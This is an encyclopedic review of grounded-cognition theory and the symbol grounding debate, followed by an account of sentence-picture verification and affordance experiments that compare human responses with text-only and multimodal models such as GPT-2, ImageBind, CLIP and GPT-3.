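# Grounded cognition and tests of sensorimotor knowledge in language models

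## The theory that concepts are built from perception and action

Grounded cognition is the view that concepts consist, at least in large part, of re-enacted states of perception, action and feeling. A person who thinks of a flower, for example, partly re-enacts seeing, smelling and picking one. Someone who had never come across a flower could still learn from books that roses have thorns, that bees visit them and that people bring them to funerals. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether such a reader would lack only some experiences or the concept itself. Large language models, the programs behind systems such as ChatGPT, learn mainly by predicting the next word in large amounts of text, and those trained only on text are a rough stand-in for that reader.

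### The symbol grounding problem

The modern argument began with a thought experiment about computers in Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese, so the characters are "meaningless squiggles" to him. By following the rules, he matches one set of characters with another and hands out answers that a Chinese speaker would accept, yet he understands nothing. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough by itself for intentionality, the property by which a thought is about something. He also argued that adding cameras and microphones would not help because, as *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) summarises his reply, they would supply "just more Chinese."

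In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a purely symbolic mind to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more characters. His proposed solution, as described in *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), puts two kinds of sensory representation underneath the symbols. Iconic representations are analogue copies of the patterns that objects produce on the senses, while categorical representations keep only the features that distinguish a category. Together they ground a basic set of names, and the rest of the language can then come from "symbol composition alone". For example, someone who has grounded "horse" and "stripes" can learn "zebra" from a description. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that Searle's criticism also covers neural networks, whereas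 Harnad criticized only symbolic AI and hoped to repair it by combining it with neural networks.

*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) makes the dictionary comparison precise by treating a dictionary as a graph that links each word to the words that define it. The graph contains loops, so nobody can learn the whole dictionary from its definitions alone. A learner must get some words from outside the dictionary, through sensorimotor experience or innate endowment. The paper aims to find the "grounding kernel", a set of words from which a learner could reach all the others through definitions. This result covers only definitions. Running text also contains patterns of use, which could carry information about the world even though definitions are circular.

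### Amodal symbols and the case against them

Harnad wanted to repair a theory of thought that arose in the mid-twentieth century, when psychologists borrowed their formats from logic and programming languages. In this theory, the mind translates part of a perceptual state into an amodal symbol, which belongs to no sensory or motor system and has only an arbitrary link to what it stands for. The concept of a chair, for example, might be a list with entries for seat, back and legs. Barsalou (1999) pointed out in *Perceptual symbol systems* that, because the link is arbitrary, the amodal symbols for blue and green need not be more alike than those for blue and red.

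Lawrence Barsalou, a psychologist who had himself worked with amodal theories, accepted that work on them had shown what any theory of concepts must explain, including how people can combine ideas without limit and make claims that are true or false. But he objected that nobody had explained how the brain turns perceptions into amodal symbols, or how those symbols connect back to things in the world. One could attach a store of perceptual memories of dogs to the amodal symbol for dog, but Barsalou argued that the memories could then represent dogs on their own, making the symbol redundant.

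Barsalou also cited neurological evidence that damage to visual areas can impair knowledge of birds, and damage to motor and touch areas can impair knowledge of tools. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as commentators in the same journal issue replied, amodal symbols might simply reside in sensory and motor areas, or perceptual activity might accompany thought without contributing to it. Barsalou found the first objection the most compelling defence of the amodal view. He answered it with behavioural results, such as the finding that the features people list for an object depend on whether some of its parts hide others, but he accepted that more evidence was needed.

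### From a perceptual state to a concept

Barsalou illustrates his own theory with the example of a car. When someone looks at a car from the side, neurons in the visual system respond to its edges, colours and shapes. Selective attention picks out one aspect of this perceptual state, such as the shape of a wheel, and largely filters out the rest. Long-term memory then stores a record of the neurons that were active for that aspect, and this record is called a perceptual symbol. It is not a picture, and it need not be conscious. It can also be vague. Some neurons respond to stripes regardless of how many there are, so a perceptual symbol of a tiger need not specify the number of stripes.

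"Perceptual" here also covers bodily movement and what Barsalou calls introspection, which includes emotions and mental operations such as comparing. The driver who presses the pedal stores the push of the foot, the roar of the engine, the vibration and perhaps some mild excitement.

As the person walks round the car, looks under the hood and climbs in, memory links these symbols into a frame, a rough spatial layout with regions for doors, wheels and windows. Seeing a second car brings back the memory of the first and directs attention to the same regions, so the symbols for the new doors are added to the door region alongside the old ones. Frequently used connections grow stronger, while symbols that compete for the same region come to inhibit each other. After many cars, the frame contains much of what it is like to see, hear and drive one. Barsalou calls the frame and the processes that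 run it a simulator, and he holds that this simulator is the concept of a car.

Later, with no car in sight, the simulator can reactivate part of what it contains. The overall shape becomes active first, then some of the regions, then, for each region, the stored detail with the strongest links to everything else already active. The result is a simulation, a partial re-enactment of earlier experience in the brain's sensory, motor and emotional systems. It is always sketchy, and it is sometimes wrong because well-learned tyres from the first car can appear in a simulation of the second. Words help control this process. "Car" links to the whole simulator and "trunk" to one region of it, and on Barsalou's account a sentence works as a set of instructions for building a simulation. Benjamin Bergen's work on embodied simulation addresses this last claim, and psychologists still dispute whether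 comprehension needs simulation.

Barsalou called this theory a high-level functional account. He left open how the brain directs attention and how it computes whether a simulation fits what it perceives.

### Combination, truth and other abstract matters

Barsalou's main purpose was to show that an old objection to perceptual theories doesn't apply to simulators. Critics had long assumed that perceptual theories treat concepts as recordings, like photographs. They objected that a photograph of snow and a photograph of a ball do not combine into the concept of a snowball, and that neither photograph is a claim that could be true or false.

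Symbols can be combined because attention has already separated experience into parts. If the symbol for a ball leaves out its colour, the simulator can add blue. Spatial relations have simulators too. The one for *above* consists of two regions of space with attention on the upper one, and a person can fill the upper region with a balloon and the lower with a cloud. The lower region can instead hold another relation, *left of*, whose own two regions contain a jet and a cloud. The result is a balloon above a jet to the left of a cloud. This nesting can in principle continue without limit, though the content restricts some combinations. People can easily simulate a running chair but find it hard to simulate a running watermelon, which has no legs.

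A proposition arises when a simulator binds to something a person perceives. For example, when someone sees an object in the sky, several simulators become active, and the one for *jet* fits best. Its simulation fuses with the perception, and this fusion amounts to the claim that the object is a jet. The simulation also supplies inferences about what is out of sight, such as pilots, luggage and fuel. If the binding fails, the proposition is false. In Barsalou's terms, the simulator is a type and the object is a token, and the mapping between them fills the role that amodal theories give to a sentence-like structure.

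Abstract concepts are the traditional difficulty for this theory, and Barsalou chose *truth* as a test case. An agent hears that there is a balloon above a cloud outside and simulates the scene. The agent then looks outside, maps the simulation onto what is there, finds that it fits, and says "It's true." On Barsalou's analysis, the concept is only the part of this episode that the agent attends to, the successful match. After many such episodes, the agent has a simulator for it. Falsity involves the same sequence with a failed match. Anger also involves a failed match, between the situation a person wants and the one they find.

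The analysis depends on introspection because memory must also store the act of comparing. Barsalou claimed to cover only one everyday sense of truth and said that a workable account does not prove that people think this way. The psychologist Barbara Landau objected in her commentary that describing the event that frames a concept still leaves open what the concept is. She has a point, since the account relies on the agent's ability to judge that a simulation fits, and Barsalou conceded in a note that he had no criterion for a satisfactory fit.

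### Symbols that depend on a body

Unlike most earlier cognitive science, the theory implies that concepts depend partly on the body. Functionalism holds that a mind is a pattern of computation that could run on any suitable hardware, much as one program runs on different computers. Amodal symbols fit this doctrine well because changing their form doesn't change what they represent. The printed word "CUP" refers to the same cup in the same way even if it is enlarged or tilted. Barsalou argued that tilting a perceptual symbol of a cup, however, makes it represent a tipped cup. Since form and meaning vary together, creatures with different senses should have somewhat different concepts. He called this variable embodiment and applied it even within our species. Because people differ slightly in colour vision, each shopper looks for bananas with a simulation of yellow suited to their own eyes.

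Barsalou applied his theory to artificial intelligence. Digital computers are amodal systems, in which a string such as 1011 might stand for a press of the period key. A machine could still have perceptual symbols if it stored parts of the states of its input devices and later reproduced them in those devices, but its concepts would have a "distinctly nonhuman character". Barsalou argued that the computers of the time could not implement a human conceptual system because they lacked the senses and muscles on which human concepts depend.

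### The case for learning from text

Thomas Landauer, a cognitive scientist at the University of Colorado, answered him in the same journal issue by citing a program that used Landauer's own method, latent semantic analysis. The method belongs to distributional semantics, which derives a word's meaning from the contexts in which it occurs. It counts how often each word appears in each passage of a large body of text and compresses the table of counts into a space with a few hundred dimensions. Words that occur in similar passages end up close together in this space, even if they never appear side by side.

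The program received only strings of letters, yet Landauer reported that it passed college-level multiple-choice tests, scored in the adult range on vocabulary and ranked essays much as expert readers did. He argued that this would be impossible if word meaning depended strongly on direct perception. He did not deny that the program could pick up perceptual information second-hand. The way writers use "mauve", for example, reflects much of what they have learned from seeing the color.

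Barsalou's reply is still the starting point for assessing any claim that a text-trained system thinks as people do. He thought amodal systems were so powerful that they could probably mimic all human behaviour, and he had never claimed otherwise. But he objected that a good fit to human data does not reveal the cause. Words that occur in similar contexts also tend to name things that look alike, so a correlation between human data and word statistics may reflect perceptual similarity. He cited his own experiments on property verification, in which people judge whether a thing has a given property. Perceptual variables still affected the answers when the strength of word associations was held constant. He also asked how word co-occurrence could pick out an object in front of someone's eyes.

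Other parts of the reply look weaker now. Barsalou doubted that such a system could combine ideas productively. This was a fair criticism of latent semantic analysis, but it describes current language models poorly, since they routinely compose new sentences. He also argued that people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, typically keep their knowledge. *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* (Lupyan et al., 2026) complicates this claim by citing studies in which people with aphasia have trouble with reasoning tasks that use no words, and with noticing that cherries and bricks share a colour.

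That paper contains the fullest recent case for the rival view. Lupyan et al. argue that a vocabulary is a stock of abstractions that many generations have worked out and that a learner acquires with little effort. Few people could invent number words, but children pick them up with the rest of the language, and adults without them struggle to represent exact quantities even in a society that counts. On their view, language is therefore a compressed model of the world as humans experience it. A strong enough learner trained to predict the next word will do better if it recovers the structure that produced the text, and Lupyan et al. cite studies in which language models recover perceptual relationships and causal links. They add that these models see orders of magnitude more language than any person does. The most direct test of their view would compare networks trained on language with networks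 trained only on other data. They predict that the networks trained without language would struggle with analogy and with reasoning about other minds, but not with the kinds of intelligence that animals have.

Harnad accepts most of these facts about performance but rejects the conclusion. His *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (December 2025) distinguishes two ways for a word to acquire meaning. In direct grounding, a learner discovers by trial, error and correction which features mark the members of a category, and so how to act on them correctly. In indirect grounding, the learner gets those features from a verbal description, which works only if the learner has already grounded the words in it. As few as 1,000 directly grounded words might be enough to learn the rest of a dictionary from definitions. Language models have not grounded even that many and have no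 means of doing so. In his view they are "cheating", using a vast set of crib notes written by people who did have grounding. Adding a camera would not be enough, because Harnad also requires the ability to act on things. He accepts that a language model can teach a person new words, since only the learner has to be grounded.

Barsalou has softened his position somewhat. In his more recent article on grounded cognition in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he writes that sensory and motor states make up concepts "at least significantly", gives language an important role, and puts more weight on action in physical and social settings. He still sees little if any compelling evidence for amodal symbols in the brain, but he lists as open questions whether they exist, whether higher brain areas hold abstractions from grounded representations, and how language coordinates simulation. In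 one common compromise, amodal symbols form the core of a concept and simulation is peripheral. He finds it remarkable "how little is understood" about abstract concepts from either side.

### What each side expects of a system trained on text

The two camps' predictions about test scores partly overlap. The argument of Lupyan et al. implies that a capable text-only model should recover much of what people know about how things look and behave. Landauer thought that adding other senses to his program would make only a small difference. Researchers can check this by comparing text-only models with multimodal ones, which also train on images, sound or other input. Barsalou's theory allows that a model could mimic human answers but implies that it would do so by a different process, so the match should weaken where word associations are not enough and people have to simulate perception or action.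 Harnad's position implies no prediction about verbal tests, because he grants that language models pass them and no score would change his conclusion.

An experiment on a language model can therefore bear on three separate questions:

- **Is the information in text?** A text-only model that gets the answers right shows that it is, at least for those items. Failure is harder to read, because more text or a better learner might have succeeded.
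- **Does the model use the information as people do?** Matching totals are not enough here. The model should respond to the same changes in the materials and make similar errors, and the experimenter has to control for simple word associations. The comparison also works in reverse. If a text-only model reproduces an effect that psychologists had read as a sign of simulation, people might be producing that effect from word associations too.
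- **Are the model's words thereby grounded?** The answer depends on what grounding requires. On Harnad's criterion a text-only model's words are ungrounded whatever it scores. Landauer, who thought the fuss over grounding overblown, would have seen little left to ask once the model handled words as people do.

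## Comprehension experiments: do people and models fill in unstated perceptual detail?

Benjamin Bergen, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, developed the part of Barsalou's theory that deals with sentences. In *Louder Than Words* (2012), he argues that people understand a sentence by simulating the scene it describes with the brain systems they use for seeing and acting, a process called embodied simulation.

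A simulation has to include details that the sentence leaves out. Barsalou pointed out that a pencil in a cup stands upright, while a pencil in a drawer lies flat. Readers who simulate the scene get the pencil's orientation as a by-product, but an amodal formula such as IN(PENCIL, CUP) doesn't contain it. If Bergen and Barsalou are right, readers should have the orientation ready even though the sentence doesn't mention it.

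### The sentence-picture verification task

Rob Stanfield, a graduate student of the psychologist Rolf Zwaan, found a way to test this, and the two published the experiment in 2001 as *The Effect of Implied Orientation Derived from Verbal Context on Picture Recognition*. A participant reads a sentence such as "He hammered the nail into the wall", presses a key, and then sees a picture of a nail. The participant must say whether the sentence mentioned the pictured object. The nail is either horizontal, as it would be in a wall, or vertical, as it would be in a floor. The right answer is "yes" for both pictures, but the 40 participants took 838 milliseconds when the orientation matched the sentence and 882 when it did not, according to the original figures listed in *Revisiting Mental Simulation in Language Comprehension* (Zwaan and Pecher, 2012).

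The same method works for other features, such as shape. An eagle in the sky has its wings spread, while an eagle in a nest has them folded. *Language Comprehenders Mentally Represent the Shapes of Objects* reports that people responded faster to a picture of an eagle when its shape matched the one implied by the sentence, even when they only had to name the picture and had no reason to compare it with the sentence.

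*Language comprehenders represent object distance both visually and auditorily* (Winter and Bergen, 2012) tested whether readers imagine a scene from a particular place by varying how far away the object was. In the first experiment, 22 participants read that they were looking at a milk bottle either in the fridge or across the supermarket, then saw a large or small picture of the bottle. They responded in 649 milliseconds when the size fitted the distance and 709 when it did not. In the second, 32 participants read about a handgun fired "right next to you" or "in the distance", then heard a loud or quiet shot. They responded in 942 milliseconds when the sound fitted the distance and 1,029 when it did not. The second result is less secure because it came mostly from the loud sounds and just missed the usual threshold for significance when the analysis treated the sentences, rather than the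 participants, as the sample.

Grammar may also affect the simulation. Winter and Bergen used the progressive in their first experiment ("You are looking at ...") because Bergen and Kathryn Wheeler had found in 2010 that it leads readers to simulate an event from the inside. The progressive presents an action as under way ("is opening the drawer"), while the perfect presents it as finished ("has opened the drawer"). In Bergen and Wheeler's experiment, sentences about hand movements sped up readers' hand movements in the same direction when written in the progressive, but not when written in the perfect.

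### How well the human effects hold up

Bergen and Wheeler's result depends on a method that has since been questioned. Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak introduced it in 2002. Their participants judged whether sentences made sense and answered by moving a hand towards or away from the body. After a sentence such as "Art handed you the pen", which describes movement towards the reader, they responded faster when the answer required moving the hand towards themselves. This action-sentence compatibility effect was large in the first experiment, at 155 milliseconds with 35 participants, and became a standard argument for embodied theories.

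*A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)* (Morey, Kaschak and colleagues, 2021) repeated one version of the ACE experiment in 18 laboratories. The team, which included Glenberg, Zwaan and Bergen, decided in advance to treat any effect under 50 milliseconds as negligible. After exclusions, 1,278 participants remained, and no laboratory found a reliable effect. Native English speakers who heard a sentence about movement towards them took an average of 1,928 milliseconds to begin a response towards the body and 1,929 milliseconds to begin one away from it.

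Morey and colleagues acknowledged that their result undermines confidence in experiments of this kind, but that other behavioural methods and brain imaging, which they did not test, also link language to the motor system. They also did not compare grammatical forms, so their result casts doubt on Bergen and Wheeler's finding but does not refute it.

The picture task has replicated better, though not for every feature. Zwaan and Pecher ran two online replications each for orientation, shape and colour. The table shows how much faster people responded to matching pictures than to mismatching ones, with the number of participants in brackets. A negative number means they were slower for matching pictures.

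| Implied feature | Original studies | First replication | Second replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | 44 ms (40) | 33 ms (164) | 38 ms (172) |
| Shape | 64 ms (42) | 57 ms (176) | 70 ms (176) |
| Colour | −138 ms (60), −154 ms (42) | 157 ms (152) | 85 ms (152) |

The shape effect is the most secure of the three. The orientation effect was so small that neither replication gave clear evidence on its own, although the combined data favoured an effect by about 25 to 1. Later work is evidence against the effect. *Investigating object orientation effects across 18 languages* (2025) tested nearly 4,000 people and found no compelling evidence that matching orientation helps. *Object Shape and Orientation Do Not Routinely Influence Performance During Language Processing* reports no reliable orientation effect in any of its three experiments. The nail in the wall is therefore one of the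 subject's weaker examples, though textbooks might well use it as an introduction.

The results for colour conflict. In Louise Connell's original studies, people responded faster to the wrong colour, such as a brown steak after reading about a steak in a butcher's window. Zwaan and Pecher's replications found the opposite, but the size of the effect depended on how they handled very slow responses. *Automatic mental simulation in native and non-native speakers* (Van Zuijlen, Singh and colleagues, 2024) found that 300 native speakers responded 106 milliseconds faster and made far fewer errors (4.3% against 13.1%) when the colour matched.

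Van Zuijlen and colleagues also removed a flaw in the usual design. When the right answer is "no", the picture shows an unrelated object whose colour rarely fits the sentence, so participants could learn to treat a matching colour as a clue that the answer is "yes". They added trials in which the colour fitted but the object was wrong, such as a pink marshmallow after a sentence implying pink paint. The effect remained, so guessing from colour does not explain it.

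Another possible explanation is that people who know a picture is coming deliberately visualize the scene to prepare for it. Pecher, van Dantzig and Zwaan had participants read a list of sentences before they saw any pictures. People still recognized objects better when the shape or orientation matched what the sentence had implied, even after 45 minutes. Zwaan and Pecher also found no significant link between the size of people's match effect and how vividly they said they could picture things. Both findings suggest that the effect comes from a less deliberate process.

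### Simulation as cause or by-product

Even a solid match effect doesn't establish what simulation contributes to comprehension. The cognitive scientists Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza argued in 2008, much as some of Barsalou's first commentators had, that sensory and motor activity might be a by-product of comprehension. As Jones, Bergen and Trott explain in *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* (2024), a reader of the hammering sentence could first work out "horizontal nail" in amodal or purely linguistic form. Activation could then spread from that representation to the visual system, just as hearing a song's title can bring the tune to mind. The matching picture would be easier to recognize, even though the reader had understood the sentence without using the visual system.

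Defenders of simulation reply that readers discover the orientation by simulating the scene. They can add that their theory predicted the match effect before anyone had looked for it, whereas an amodal theory has to assume that readers draw a conclusion the task doesn't require. The simulation theory did make the riskier prediction, but the task can't distinguish the two accounts. It detects only whether visual information is active by the time the picture appears, and both accounts imply that it is. To separate them, an experimenter would have to disrupt the simulation and see whether comprehension suffers.

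Liu and Bergen, who work within the embodied approach, raise a problem for it in *When do language comprehenders mentally simulate locations?* Studies of the action-sentence effect had reported that people simulate movements but not the places where the movements end. People understand sentences about places, and if they can do so without simulating those places, simulation may not be necessary for understanding.

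### The same materials for multimodal models

Jones and colleagues argue that such disputes are hard to resolve because verbal theories are too vague to make different predictions. A computer model is explicit, and if it shows a match effect, its mechanism is enough to produce one. They therefore gave the materials from the human experiments to several multimodal models.

Their main model was ImageBind, from 2023, which builds on a 2021 design called CLIP. CLIP has two networks, one for text and one for images, which each turn their input into a vector, a long list of numbers. Training on captioned images adjusts the networks so that an image's vector is similar to its own caption's vector and dissimilar to those of other images' captions. ImageBind extends this to sound and other kinds of input.

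The models have no keypress reaction times to measure, so Jones and colleagues used cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. They tested whether the vector for "He hammered the nail into the wall" was closer to the vector for a picture of a horizontal nail than to the one for a vertical nail. Each item had two sentences and two pictures or sounds, each matching one of the sentences. A model could not succeed merely by favouring one picture, because that picture was correct for only one of the two sentences.

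The first experiment compared the original sentences with the pictures and sounds. The second used new sentences that stated the feature outright, such as "The nail was horizontal," to find where a model failed. One test compared these explicit sentences with the original ones, to see whether the model had inferred the feature from the text. The other compared them with the pictures and sounds, to see whether the model registered the feature there. The table gives the results for ImageBind, with a p-value wherever there was a match effect. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if matching had no effect on the model.

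| Implied feature | Sets | Original sentence and picture or sound | Original and explicit sentence | Explicit sentence and picture or sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 60 | p < 0.001 | p = 0.003 | p < 0.001 |
| Colour | 12 | p = 0.037 | no effect | p < 0.001 |
| Orientation | 24 | no effect | no effect | p < 0.001 |
| Size | 32 | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Loudness | 24 | no effect | no effect | no effect |

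The shape effect also appeared in all three CLIP models the team tried. The colour effect is much less certain, because one p-value of 0.037 is weak evidence when five features are tested. The only CLIP model that showed it was the one whose text and image networks ImageBind reuses, which is close to testing the same model twice. Even the significant differences were tiny, at around 0.01 in cosine similarity, though differences between human reaction times are small too. *Multimodal Language Models Show Evidence of Embodied Simulation* (Jones and Trott, 2024) reports similar results. Models matched "The egg was in the skillet" with a fried egg rather than one in its shell, but results for colour and orientation were mixed.

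The second experiment shows that ImageBind's problem with orientation was inferring it from the text. The model could match "The nail was horizontal" with the right picture, but it did not connect hammering a nail into a wall with a horizontal nail. It failed both tests for size and loudness. Jones and colleagues suggest that captions seldom depend on how near the viewer is, so training did little to teach the model to track distance.

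They also ran the sentence-to-sentence test on two early text-only models. GPT-2, from 2019, showed no sign of a match effect for any feature, and BERT did no better. They see this as consistent with the idea that visual training helps a model infer unstated features. The evidence is thin, since the difference between GPT-2 and ImageBind was not itself significant (p = 0.203). The test may also have been a poor measure of what GPT-2 had learned. It averaged the activity in the model's last layer, which was trained to predict the next word rather than to summarise a sentence, and it did not ask the model directly about unstated features such as which way a nail was pointing.

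### Predicting human reaction times

A model can be sensitive to a feature without behaving as people do, so in the third experiment Jones and colleagues used the models' similarity scores to predict reaction times from the earlier human studies. Most of the data came from Zwaan and Pecher, with 8,410 trials for shape and 7,480 for orientation. Across all the data, people were 47 milliseconds slower when the picture or sound did not match.

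If a model's scores captured the cause of this delay, whether an item matched should not help predict reaction times once the analysis included those scores. GPT-2's scores did not predict reaction times. ImageBind's did, but only for shape, and matching still had a clear effect after controlling for them (p < 0.001). Jones and colleagues conclude that implied sensory features play a larger part in human comprehension than in these models. They may be right, but the test is harsh because noise in the scores would leave some of the effect unexplained even if the model worked on the right principle.

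The fourth experiment tested whether it matters how a model combines language and vision. CLIP processes them separately and combines them only at the end. BridgeTower has separate streams that influence each other along the way, and ViLT processes words and image patches in a single network from the start. Jones and colleagues loosely compare these designs to theories of the mind. CLIP resembles Mahon and Caramazza's view, in which the senses send information to a separate conceptual system, and ViLT resembles the strongest embodied theories, in which language and perception use the same mechanisms.

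ViLT's scores predicted human reaction times for shape best. CLIP trailed it by 74 points on the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises complexity. A gap of more than 4 usually counts as meaningful. The amount of training data cannot explain ViLT's lead, because ViLT was trained on about 4 million captioned images and CLIP on 400 million. But BridgeTower, which also mixes the two streams and had as much training data as ViLT, came last, 143 points behind. If closer integration explained ViLT's success, BridgeTower should have beaten CLIP. For orientation and size, the three models predicted reaction times about equally well.

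### What a match effect in a model can show

All of these models are several years old and small by current standards. The text and image networks in ImageBind have 934 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while large language models have many billions. The older models' failures on orientation, size and loudness are therefore weak evidence of how a current vision-language model would handle the same sentences.

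The models' successes will stay informative for longer than their failures, because one working example is enough to show that a mechanism can do something. CLIP has no body and never acts on anything, yet it learned to connect an eagle in the sky with spread wings by learning which pictures go with which captions. A match effect alone therefore doesn't prove that a person has re-enacted an experience. Jones and colleagues note that the model's link between text and image could also be read as a rough account of how simulation works in people. The data don't favour either reading, and the models' failure to explain the whole human effect is a problem for both.

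The 18-language study makes it less clear that people show an orientation effect, so ImageBind's insensitivity to orientation may be less of a departure from human behaviour than it seemed when the paper came out in 2024. The shape effect is firmly established in people, and the models show it too.

None of this answers Mahon and Caramazza's objection, which is about causation. Models could help, since a researcher can train one with and without images, or disable its visual component, and then test whether it still infers the nail's orientation. The comparison of GPT-2 with ImageBind was a rough version of that experiment, but the two models differed in their training task as well as in whether they were trained on images.

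## Affordance experiments: do models know what objects can be used for?

An affordance is an action that an object or setting makes possible for a given agent. A chair, for example, affords sitting to a person but not to an elephant. The psychologist James Gibson set out the idea in 1979. *Body size as a metric for the affordable world* reports that people group objects by the actions they afford, with a boundary near human body size. When people imagined being as small as a cat, the boundary moved towards smaller objects.

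If concepts come from perception and action, affordances ought to be hard to learn from text. Ordinary uses are a poor test of this, because people write about them all the time. In *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?* (2019), Forbes, Holtzman and Choi trained several models to judge whether an action goes with an object, as driving goes with a boat. The best model, BERT, scored 0.87 out of 1, compared with 0.83 for a human expert who judged a sample of 50 pairs. The task was easy, since always giving the most common answer scored 0.82. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) cites this work as evidence that models learn affordances mostly because text mentions them.

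BERT did much worse when it had to link actions to properties, for example that anything you can plug in uses electricity. It scored 0.36, compared with the expert's 0.65. Forbes and colleagues attribute this to what is now called reporting bias, the tendency of writers to leave out what readers already know. For example, people rarely write that a house they can walk into must be bigger than they are.

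Unusual uses are harder still because people rarely write about them. Most people have never tried to chip ice off a windshield with a golf club or a ham sandwich, but they know the golf club would work better. *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances* (Jones, Chang and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to argue that people pick up such knowledge incidentally, by handling things. A model trained on text would have to infer it from how people write about golf clubs and sandwiches in other situations.

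### The shirt, the glasses and the towel

In *Symbol Grounding and Meaning* (2000), Arthur Glenberg and David Robertson used 18 scenarios to study unusual uses of objects. In one scenario, Erik has been wading barefoot in a lake and needs something to get dry. Depending on the version, he dries his feet with his shirt, his glasses or his towel. The shirt is the afforded object, the glasses are non-afforded, and the towel is related, because towels and drying often appear in the same contexts.

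Glenberg and Robertson were challenging latent semantic analysis, the method Landauer had used to defend learning from text. They chose their materials using the method's similarity scores. Across the scenarios, the average similarity between the object and a key word in the sentence was 0.06 for afforded objects, 0.06 for non-afforded objects and 0.25 for related ones. On average, then, the scores did not distinguish objects that would work, such as the shirt in Erik's scenario, from objects that would not, such as the glasses.

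People easily distinguished afforded uses from non-afforded ones. Twenty-four students rated the sentences from 1 (virtual nonsense) to 7 (completely sensible). Those who gave these ratings before any others averaged 4.32 for afforded uses, 1.31 for non-afforded uses and 6.10 for related ones. Because the experiment was designed so that latent semantic analysis would fail, the finding is that people were using something that the method had not extracted from text.

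Glenberg and Robertson proposed that a reader first links each phrase to an object or to a perceptual symbol in Barsalou's sense, then derives the object's affordances, and finally checks whether these fit together in the way the grammar requires. A sentence about Erik drying something with his glasses fails this check because ordinary glasses can't dry things. But if the reader learns that Erik is clowning around in a huge pair of glasses carved out of sponge, the sentence makes sense at once, even though the word "glasses" is the same.

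Glenberg and Robertson gave two reasons to doubt that the students had simply learned facts about shirts. They said that they had invented the uses themselves, and that the low similarity scores showed the words rarely shared a context. The second reason assumes that latent semantic analysis captures everything that can be learned from text. Curt Burgess, who had helped to develop a similar model, disputed their conclusion in *Theory and operational definitions in computational memory models* (2000). A better text-trained system could settle the dispute if it distinguished the use of the shirt from the use of the glasses.

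### The same scenarios in 2022

Such a system became available about twenty years later. The 2022 team, which included Bergen, gave the 18 scenarios to three neural language models trained only on text. BERT and RoBERTa each had about 340 million parameters, while GPT-3 had 175 billion and was trained on far more text.

The main measure was surprisal, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a word in its context. For example, suppose that after "He used his" a model gives "shirt" a probability of 1/64 and "glasses" a probability of 1/1,024. Since 64 = 2^6 and 1,024 = 2^10, the surprisals are 6 bits and 10 bits. The 4-bit difference means that "glasses" is 16 times less likely than "shirt" under the model. A model sensitive to affordances should give higher surprisal to non-afforded objects.

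GPT-3 processes text from left to right, so its prediction of the object can draw on Erik's need to get dry but not on the later phrase "to dry his feet". Jones and colleagues therefore also calculated its average surprisal over the object and the rest of the sentence. BERT and RoBERTa can use the words on both sides, so the team hid the object and measured how well each of these models predicted it. All the analyses controlled for how common the object's name is.

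Only GPT-3 separated afforded from non-afforded uses, both for the object alone (chi-squared 9.125, p = 0.003) and for the object with the words after it (chi-squared 6.617, p = 0.010). RoBERTa's surprisal differed between the towel and the shirt, a distinction that word association provides, but not between the shirt and the glasses. GPT-3 showed the reverse pattern, which suggests that it relied on more than association, though it also missed a distinction that people make.

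The second study collected new human ratings. In the original experiment, each student had rated all three versions of a scenario and could compare them, so this time each person saw only one version of each scenario. After exclusions, 2,142 ratings from 123 people remained. People again found related uses more sensible than afforded ones, and afforded uses far more sensible than non-afforded ones.

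The team then tested whether the models could account for the gap between afforded and non-afforded uses. GPT-3's surprisal for the object explained 13% of the variance in the ratings, more than any other model measure, while the label "afforded" or "non-afforded" alone explained 34%. Adding the label to an analysis that already included surprisal clearly improved the fit (chi-squared 36.8, p < 0.001), so surprisal did not capture everything about affordances that mattered to people.

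Jones and colleagues first ask a weak question, whether a model is sensitive to affordances at all. They found that GPT-3 was, which already undermines the broad conclusion drawn in 2000, because GPT-3 had learned only from text. The paper's title refers to their strong question, whether what a model learns from text accounts for human judgments, and they found that it did not.

The paper's abstract puts GPT-3's share at one third of the effect, loosely comparing 0.13 with 0.34. Those figures measure how much each predictor explains by itself, not how much the two overlap. The strong test was also hard to pass because Glenberg and Robertson had written the sentences so that people would accept one kind and reject the other. The label therefore nearly restates the human judgment, while surprisal varies with everything that makes a word likely or unlikely.

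### Is a missing body the reason?

Glenberg's explanation is that people simulate using the object and language models can't. The 2022 result is consistent with this, but Jones and colleagues say it is equally consistent with models lacking innate knowledge of concepts, a capacity for deliberate reasoning, or a workspace for holding intermediate results. They suggest testing whether people's judgments depend on their bodies, for example by limiting people's experience with the objects or occupying their non-linguistic systems while they read.

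The sample of eighteen scenarios is also very small. It was enough to detect a difference with GPT-3, but it may partly explain BERT's failure. Another problem is that the non-afforded objects might simply be odder to mention. Glenberg and Robertson addressed this in a second experiment, where the same object was afforded in one sentence and not in another. For instance, a person can reach a ceiling tile with a raised broom but not while scrubbing on hands and knees. The 2022 study repeated only the first experiment.

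The larger problem is that surprisal measures how unexpected a wording is, not whether the model would judge the act sensible. Reporting bias makes the two differ. People who dry their feet on a shirt seldom write about it, so a good predictor of text should give the sentence a low probability even if the model has the information needed to work out that a shirt would work. These two studies asked the human participants for explicit judgments but did not ask the models for any.

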